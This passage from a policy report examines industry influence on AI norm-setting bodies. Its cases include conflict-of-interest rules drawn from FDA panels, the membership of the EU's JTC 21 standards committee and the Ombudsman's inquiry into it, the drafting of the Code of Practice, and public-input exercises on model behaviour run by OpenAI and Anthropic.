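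None of this shows that funding changes what researchers think AI should do, and nobody appears to have tested that directly. Industry influence through academics came up in 10 of the 17 interviews Wei and colleagues held with AI policy experts, but those were opinions about how influence works. Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 university researchers for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* and found that the researchers resisted industry's interests in some ways and used them for their own ends in others.

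*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found that staff at leading AI companies regularly discussed AI systems that improve themselves, while academics were systematically sceptical. The paper suggests that closeness to the newest systems and differences in culture may explain this. Company staff may have known more, so the disagreement is not evidence that their salaries biased them.

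Bias would also be harder to define than in the drug studies, where the sponsor obviously wants a yes vote. A developer might oppose a strict testing rule because of its cost, or support it because smaller competitors could not afford to comply. Researchers would have to establish what the developer wanted before looking at how its grant holders voted.

### What the rules can fix

Exclusion, the strictest rule, keeps people with specified ties off a panel. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of any AI provider. Exclusion works against both payment and selection because it removes the expert's opinions along with the tie. The evidence from medicine is encouraging but limited. The FDA tightened its limits on conflicts of interest in 2008, and a study of meetings from that year onwards found a weaker link between ties and votes than three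 earlier studies had. Nejstgaard and colleagues thought the new limits might explain this.

For independence rules to help, organisations also have to follow them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* looked at 41 organisations that said most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline for which most committee members disclosed payments from medical companies.

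Recusal is a milder rule, under which a member with a tie to a company stays on the panel but sits out decisions that affect that company. This suits a committee that judges different companies' drugs one at a time. It is less useful for general AI rules, which affect every developer, because a member with a tie to any developer would have to sit out nearly every decision.

Cooling-off periods temporarily bar people from joining a panel after a tie to a company ends, or from taking company jobs after they leave the panel. A ban on later jobs is meant to weaken the hope of future employment, one of the favours that Laffont and Tirole listed. But delay alone removes little of a job's value. An expert who discounts the future by 10% a year would value a $100,000 job that came two years late at about $83,000. The ban would probably reduce the job's appeal more by making the offer uncertain, since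 the managers who felt grateful to the expert might have left by then.

A panel can also take its money from an independent body. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding streams for AI research and policy work. The tobacco industry's experience shows how such a body can fail. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to cancer, American cigarette makers created what became the Council for Tobacco Research. Distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board, and by 1986 the industry could cite over $130 million in research support. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that usually lawyers controlled the funding, and they rejected any proposal that acknowledged nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. Most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. A fund for AI panels would therefore need trustees whom developers could not appoint or remove, and income that did not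 depend on the panels' conclusions.

Charities can replace companies as funders, but they have aims of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI EvaluatorForum, an association of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing of AI models. He argues that many of its members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have made AI safety one of their main causes, and that their staff move between these charities and the AI companies. Donors can also have stakes in developers. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that a United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A rule that covers only direct payments from developers would not cover such ties, although the ties do not show that anyone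 changed a finding.

The FDA's rules have a similar gap. Its committees include patient and consumer representatives, who seldom take money directly from drug companies. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that at 38% of meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group with drug company funding. At 11% of meetings, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. An AI panel that reserves seats for children's charities or disability groups should check who funds those groups as well as who pays their representatives.

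### Balanced membership

A convenor can instead accept that members have interests and try to balance them. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. It also requires safeguards to keep the appointing official and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice. Conflict rules also apply. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that federal regulations require a review of members' interests and affiliations.

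A balanced panel is the natural remedy when companies select people who already agree with them, and it can also address biases that don't come from company money. In one study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, although the confidence interval, 0.92 to 4.77, was too wide to rule out chance. The radiologists may have believed in screening because it was their profession and a source of income, so they could have favored it without being bribed.

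But the Act does not specify which points of view must be represented. An AI panel could have equal numbers of people who fear catastrophe and people who fear overregulation, yet nobody who worries about discrimination or harm to children. American judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce the requirement. In 2008, a federal appeals court refused to order the government to put a public health representative on certain trade committees because it found no usable standard in the law.

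### Are there enough independent experts?

The main objection to strict exclusion is that it removes the people who know most. Before the 2008 changes, the FDA regularly waived its conflict rules when it judged that its need for an expert outweighed the conflict of interest, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. Pham-Kanter, quoted by Relias Media, warned that simply counting financial ties would "lose some good along with the bad".

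Medicine seems to have enough people without ties to fill most seats. On the FDA committees that Pham-Kanter studied, an average of 13% of participants had reported an interest in a company whose drug was under review. In Denmark, *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found conflicts for 135 of 254 guideline authors, which leaves 119 with none that the researchers could find. The share of authors without conflicts varied by field. Only 14% of the authors from the Danish anaesthesiologists' society had conflicts, but in eight of the 45 guidelines every author did.

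The shortage of independent experts is worse among the most prominent people. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,210 researchers who had published papers about social media in leading journals. Only 21% had detectable ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but almost all of those with six or more such papers did. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. AI may well follow the same pattern, since three of these four firms are major AI developers. If it does, a convenor will find hardly anyone independent among famous researchers but plenty among less prominent ones.

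It is harder to say whether the panel would lose much knowledge. Industry-connected papers about social media had about twice the impact of independent ones, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether this came from better data, publicity campaigns or the researchers themselves. In AI, access to developers' information is an advantage. In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's survey of its members, 72% of independent AI researchers called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work (*State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, 2026). *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) rejects a complete separation between industry and universities partly because working with companies gives academics data they could not otherwise get.

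A panel can learn from people with company ties without giving them a vote. It can call them as witnesses, question them in front of their critics, and ask them to leave before it deliberates. This would answer most of the objection, although the panel would still depend on what developers let the witnesses reveal.

The effect of an independence rule depends more on how far back it reaches than on whether it is called exclusion. Of the 33 AI ethics researchers whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could establish, 14 had never received a grant from a technology company as faculty, but only one had no past tie of any kind. A lifetime ban would therefore have left one eligible researcher across four leading universities, plus any among the 16 whose funding was unknown. Scientific journals commonly ask authors to declare ties from the past three to five years. A similar limit for AI panels would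 exclude recent consultants without disqualifying a professor for an internship 20 years ago.

### An independence rule that shifted control

Whoever writes an independence rule decides which ties disqualify someone, and can use that power to change who sits on a panel. In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone who held one of the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. He said members of three committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years. The directive exempted state, local and tribal agencies, and placed no similar ban on scientists employed or funded by the industries the EPA regulates.

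Pruitt's concern had some basis, since a scientist who hopes for another grant may hesitate to contradict the agency that awards it, as a consultant might with a client. But the EPA awarded grants through competitive scientific review and had previously accepted that grant holders could give independent advice. Because the agency funds much of the university research on pollution, the ban mainly affected academics. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2019 that academics' share of the EPA's Science Advisory Board had fallen by more than 20 percentage points since January 2017.

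Scientists and environmental groups sued in several courts. In February 2020, a federal judge in New York ruled for the Natural Resources Defense Council because the EPA had given no reasoned explanation for the ban. She struck the ban down that April, and the agency decided not to appeal. In March 2020, an appeals court in Boston let the Union of Concerned Scientists pursue its claim that the directive violated the Advisory Committee Act. It held that judges could enforce the act's balance requirement in such a case. In April, an appeals court in Washington ruled that the EPA had failed to explain why it was abandoning its earlier policy.

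None of these courts found that the committees had become unbalanced, and a directive with better reasons might have survived. An AI body could produce the same kind of shift by excluding everyone with a grant from an AI safety charity while admitting developers' consultants, or by doing the reverse. If a developer wrote such a rule for its own council, critics could not challenge it on the grounds that defeated Pruitt's directive, because the Advisory Committee Act and the duty to explain a change of policy bind only federal agencies.

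## Have companies captured the bodies that write AI standards and codes?

Researchers have looked for capture across AI policy by interviewing people who follow it closely and counting the tactics that journalists report. They have found a lot of company influence with both methods, but can't show whether any particular rule would have been different without it. The committee writing standards for the European Union's AI Act and the group that drafted the EU's Code of Practice are better cases for examining that question.

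### What interviews and news stories can show

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans who worked in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. They gave each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most at the time.

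| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the US an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Putting sympathetic professors on advisory boards |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to famous chief executives |
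| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm promising money to like-minded candidates |

Influence through the media also came up in seven interviews. Because the researchers supplied the list, the numbers reflect which channels the interviewees recognised, and a channel that came up 15 times may have had less effect than one that came up four times. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues warned against declaring capture while the rules were still under debate.

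In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports. They looked for these patterns in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common were arguments that regulation is excessive or stifles innovation, and attempts to get around existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

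Coding news stories can show that companies used the same argument in several countries, and it gives other researchers a list of tactics to look for. It can't show how common each tactic is, because journalists write more about public fights than about quiet meetings, or whether a tactic worked. An executive who argues that a rule would slow innovation may be right, and a company can break copyright law without influencing any norm-setting body. Most of the 249 cases are therefore evidence of influence or attempted influence, and finding capture requires following a particular rule from its first draft to its last.

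### Who sits on Europe's AI standards committee?

In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management and human oversight. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has had to settle questions that the AI Act leaves open. For example, the Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but doesn't define how much risk that is. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI standards are the first that companies will use to show that they respect fundamental rights.

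Two counts of the committee's members seem to contradict each other.

| | Campaign group's count | Committee's own questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other websites | Members' answers about themselves |
| People covered | 143, of more than 200 | Not public |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half |

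The first count comes from *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so the group searched online for people who said they belonged to it, or whose colleagues said they did. It found 143 people, including 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies and 13 from civil society, but could not confirm every membership. If the committee had exactly 200 members, including all 143, companies and consultancies could have made up between 39% and 68% of it, depending on who the other 57 were.

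The second count appears in the European Commission's 2026 reply to an official inquiry. A task group on inclusiveness, chaired by a trade union representative, had surveyed members on their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The Commission did not say how many members responded, and the results are on an internal platform that requires a login. Civil society members would be overrepresented in the results if they were more willing than company staff to answer a survey about diversity.

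Both counts could be accurate. Corporate Europe Observatory's four groups leave out 29 of the 143 people. If all 29 worked for public authorities or for themselves, then 65 people, or 45%, would belong to the groups that the Commission added together. If seven of the 24 consultants also described themselves as independent, those groups would have a majority. The dispute therefore depends largely on whom the consultants work for, and they do not have to declare their clients publicly. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

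The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory* acknowledged in January 2025 that industry was still in the majority. The membership may have changed after that, or the questionnaire may have classified people differently. Outsiders cannot find out which, because the committee's code of conduct forbids members to reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent. Even Commission officials, who can log in to the platform, see only members' names and the national standards bodies that appointed them.

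### Why a headcount is not enough

Even a complete list of members would not show who controls the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text. Another expert had seen people from seven countries voice similar opinions, which looked like consensus, but they all had the same line manager.

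National standards bodies cast the final votes, and each agrees its position beforehand with a committee of its members. According to Euronews (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory put the corporate share of these committees at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees, but a small firm or a charity can rarely afford to. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position agreed at home, but a delegation head who attends every meeting can do a lot to shape it.

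EU law reserves a place in the standard-setting process for four organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. They receive EU funding but have no vote. The Commission put their average yearly grants at between €366,000 for the workers' organisation and €1.65 million for the small-business one, and this money has to cover standards of every kind, not only those for AI.

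These organisations do have influence, however. The small-business organisation leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management, two of the most important. Consumer representatives follow every working group. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) also lists charities concerned with children's rights and equality at the committee's plenary in November 2025, which about 200 people registered to attend. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups.

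### The fight over an international standard

A dispute over quality management is more revealing than either headcount because its outcome is known. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for keeping their products in line with the law. The global standards bodies ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also JTC 21's editor for the European version. According to an expert who sat on both the global and the European committee, large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the existing text.

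ISO/IEC 42001 fitted the AI Act badly because it deals with how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates products. The standard also defines "risk" as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard, a company could have weighed harm to the public against its own lost profit. After an argument that delayed the work by more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission later ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act.

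The episode meets some of Carpenter and Moss's three requirements for a charge of capture. The Act's stated aims describe the public interest, and adopting the international text would have moved the standard away from them. There is also some evidence that companies tried to bring this about, though much of it comes from one anonymous expert. But the shift did not happen. The companies failed on the main point, partly because the Commission can refuse a standard that falls short of the law.

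Companies may have had more success with other standards. More than a third of those that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, and company representatives had edited six of the seven international texts with a named editor. Whoever writes the first draft has some control over the agenda, because later members argue over that draft instead of comparing it with alternatives. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, described companies submitting their internal policies when a working group had not yet written anything. A resemblance alone does not prove harm, because an international text may be good. Establishing harm would require comparing each borrowed clause with the Act, as the Commission did for ISO/IEC 42001.

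Delay could also benefit companies that would rather keep the work at the global level. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected companies of causing it on purpose, and one expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed raised the same possibility. The delay could also have innocent causes, since the committee works by consensus and nobody had turned fundamental rights into technical requirements before. When the Commission replied to the inquiry in February 2026, the EU had not yet officially cited any of the AI standards, and the Commission was considering its own guidance to fill the gap.

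### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's members, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes to the public and ensure a better balance of interests. It based its legal argument on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held in one that the Commission must monitor the standards organisations' work in detail, and in the other that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

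The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect a list of the members' names and affiliations. She also noted that the Commission had earlier denied responsibility for how the standards organisations work, which seemed hard to reconcile with the court's rulings.

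The European Commission replied that it did take responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result. Seven of its officials were registered observers on JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. The Commission also decided to assess the finished standards itself. For some earlier standards, it had relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young, which works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21.

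The Commission rejected most of the demands for openness. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the EU cites it, so the court's ruling on access did not cover drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the standards. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its technical knowledge.

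That last point justifies allowing company experts, but not hiding who employs them, because publishing affiliations would not remove anyone from the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. The argument about drafts is legally stronger, but accepting it would give the public access only after the committee has made its choices.

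In an April 2026 letter about a *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its inclusion efforts. She still wanted to know whether it had legal means to demand more openness. The court had not decided whether the public's interest in finished standards extended to minutes and participant lists.

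Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the organisations more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

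The decision does not clear JTC 21 of capture. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and the Ombudsman was judging whether the Commission had supervised them properly. But her finding about the Commission's review makes strong capture less likely, because companies would have to get a bad standard past the Commission as well as the committee. The rules on openness may change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission had proposed a new law to replace the current regulation on European standards.

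### The Code of Practice

The AI Act relies on a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. This became more valuable once authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness reported.

The drafting was more open than JTC 21's. The Commission named the 13 independent experts who chaired or co-chaired the working groups, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. It received 430 submissions at the start, and successive drafts were public. But the developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend, as Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out.

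There were practical reasons for these workshops. Developers know what their models can do and which tests are feasible, and a voluntary code achieves little if they all refuse to sign it. But nobody with an opposing interest was there to dispute what the developers said. If a developer told the chairs a test was impossible, an outside researcher who had run a similar one could not object on the spot.

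Of the changes made between drafts, the one on discrimination looks most like a concession to developers. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a separate list, in an appendix, of further risks that developers might consider. The final code of July 2025 requires every developer that signs the safety chapter to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over what they find.

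Manipulation, by contrast, stayed on the main list from the first draft to the end, although it is difficult to assess and a finding could embarrass a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people. If developers had controlled the list, they would have had reason to remove manipulation too.

Moving discrimination off the main list was arguably a shift away from the public interest, since the AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights. But the change could also have an innocent explanation, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and much simpler systems can discriminate, such as a program that sorts job applications. To prove capture, a critic would need evidence of what developers told the chairs in private, and some reason to think the chairs would otherwise have kept discrimination on the main list.

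The code may require less than the Act in other places too. The Ombudsman examined possible gaps between the two, including on reporting energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She closed an inquiry into energy data in October 2026, which her office reported under the headline *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*. Such a gap saves developers work, but they may have played no part in creating it.

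Companies complained instead that the code was too strict. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company has reason to call any rule too strict if doing so might weaken the next version, so complaints from both sides do not show that the code struck the right balance. Still, Meta's refusal shows that one of the largest developers did not get the code it wanted.

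### Do companies want weak rules or strict ones?

People who accuse AI companies of capture often mean opposite things. Some fear that companies will weaken the rules or prevent them. Others, following Stigler, fear that the largest companies will support strict rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules. Their examples included attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One thought developers had not yet made enough money from their products to worry about barriers to entry. That was in early 2024, and the argument is weaker now that the leading developers sell their models on a large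 scale. The other thought regulation would hardly matter as a barrier when training a model could cost a billion dollars. That argument still applies to companies that want to build the most advanced models, but not to the many smaller firms that build products on top of them.

There is also some support for the opposite view, that large companies want strict rules in order to keep out competitors. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they would avoid new costs and their competitors would have to catch up. Several companies have also called for regulation in public, but Wei and colleagues note that many of them are much less supportive in private. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would have reason to lobby for them in private too.

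Lobbying by newcomers is hard to interpret. Two interviewees mentioned Mistral, a French start-up. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the AI Act. A company that wanted weak rules would do this, but so would a small company that expected strict rules to help its larger rivals.

A single rule can also be both too weak to protect the public and too expensive for small firms. Suppose a standard requires every provider to keep a 200-page risk file of the kind a large developer already has. The file costs that developer nothing extra, but a start-up must spend €300,000 to produce one. If the file does little to make the product safer, the standard gives the large developer an advantage with almost no benefit to the public. Companies offering their internal policies as first drafts, as Shrishak described,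 could easily lead to standards like this.

So far, JTC 21's record fits the fear of weak rules better. The expert who sat on both committees said that lobbying had kept many international standards as recommendations because requirements are expensive for companies. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, also said that many participants preferred best practice to requirements that authorities could enforce. Large companies that wanted to burden their rivals would have pushed for more requirements.

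The distinction matters when a convenor chooses panel members. Adding small companies would help prevent rules designed to keep them out of the market. It would help much less against weak rules, since small companies also want low compliance costs. To prevent weak rules, the panel would need more members who answer to the people the rules are meant to protect.

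## How much control does a developer keep when it asks others how its AI should behave?

A developer that consults the public or a panel of experts keeps nearly all the control. It can decline the advice of its own survey or council, whereas companies have to accept the standards that JTC 21 writes. OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked about a thousand people how their models should behave, and both published enough detail to show where those people had input.

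### OpenAI's survey, step by step

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey on the company's Model Spec. OpenAI ran all seven of the steps at which a party can take control of a norm-setting body, and the participants supplied only their opinions. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

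Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts from an imaginary user, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons, but did not review the Model Spec itself. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI's researchers, reports that the team built the prompts around twelve principles from the February 2025 Spec that people might reasonably dispute, such as avoiding erotica and presenting any point on a spectrum of opinion. The team then used a model to generate different views of the ideal answer, and answers to match. Participants could therefore disagree with OpenAI mainly on matters where it already had a rule. None of the twelve principles concerned advertising, the use of people's conversations as training data, or whether teenagers should have the product.

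For each prompt, participants also rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, and they could add their own. Other participants did not see these additions, so an idea that OpenAI had not anticipated could not gather support. After OpenAI had already changed the Spec, Hitzig and colleagues turned the ratings into a score as a research tool. They multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a ready-made criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same rating.

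OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The overall agreement rate depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose people agree with the Spec 90% of the time on honesty and 60% of the time on political and sexual content. If two thirds of the prompts are about honesty, the average is 80%. If only one third are, the average is 70%, even though people's opinions are the same.

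The agreement figure of about 80% also depends on the model that ranked the answers. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Where the Spec is vague, the model may have ranked answers by what people generally like, which would raise agreement without showing that people like the Spec. OpenAI could check this by rerunning the model without the Spec, and then with a version rewritten to contradict the participants. If agreement stayed near 80%, the Spec would have contributed little to it.

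OpenAI drafted changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtler preferences, such as that participants would want OpenAI's models to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this method is hard to extend to many more people.

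OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing the participants' preferences against its safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that can't be seen in a single conversation, such as mass manipulation. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and it accepted that they might not match what people had meant. It could have reached many of them, since 685 of the original participants returned to rank new answers in a follow-up study, but the purpose of that study was to test the scoring method.

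OpenAI released the survey data, which limits its control somewhat because outside researchers can look for popular proposals that the staff overlooked. But they can't use the data to learn what people think about questions that OpenAI never asked.

### What OpenAI did with the answers

OpenAI divided proposals into clarifications that fitted the Spec's existing principles and changes to those principles. It also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to rules high in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the top rules, which override anything that users or other companies ask of the model.

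Summaries by OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) report the same three decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | It could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |
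| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI favoured it in principle, but safeguards needed more research and product work |

The adopted change was modest, because the Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the survey process with several improvements in the September 2025 edition. The process may also have led to an example in the October edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) that tells models to help a user who wants a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" is harmful. Criticism of pseudoscience was one of the areas where participants had disagreed with the Spec, though the example could have had another origin.

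Both proposals that OpenAI rejected or postponed would have loosened its rules, and many of its customers would have welcomed them. So OpenAI does not seem to have overridden the public for profit in these decisions. A harder test would be a proposal that protected users at the company's expense, such as having the chatbot end very long conversations late at night. The prompts gave participants little opportunity to suggest one.

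OpenAI had sought public input before the survey. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies, also with around 1,000 people. Since the survey, the company has updated the Spec in October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, without crediting public input for any of those updates in its release notes. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one regular source of changes, alongside problems found in testing, new company policies and new products.

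### Anthropic's earlier experiment

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, gave participants more room to raise their own ideas. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They screened recruits for some familiarity with AI because participants in a pilot had seemed confused or uninterested.

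The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, and participants added more than 1,100 and cast about 38,000 votes. A good idea from one participant could win the support of hundreds, which was not possible for the criteria in OpenAI's survey.

The organisers still had two opportunities to shape the result. As moderators, they removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Most of these categories are uncontroversial, but a developer has a lot of discretion in judging what is feasible. They then merged similar statements that had broad support and rewrote them as training instructions, most of which began "Choose the response that". The public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about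 half, and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, including age, race and disability. So public input need not make a model worse, though a better bias score does not show that the model followed the participants' wishes more generally.

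The direct effect on Anthropic's products was small. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for Claude. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback during the writing, but its staff wrote the document and decide when to change it.

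### Councils that can only advise

Expert councils have more time than survey participants to consider a hard question, but they usually have no more authority. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that the council's role is to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI had consulted some of the members about parental controls before the council formally existed. They advised on which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments influenced the tone of the messages.

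OpenAI's plan to allow erotica was a harder test of the council's influence. OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025. Within hours, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He had not warned his staff. He suggested that the feature would increase growth and revenue.

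Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that all eight council members warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company kept developing the feature. At one point its system for estimating users' ages mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder puts the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week, so that error rate could have let through about 12 million of them.

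OpenAI postponed the feature in early March 2026 and shelved it indefinitely later that month, after opposition from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The company said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the restrictions remained and that OpenAI had set no launch date.

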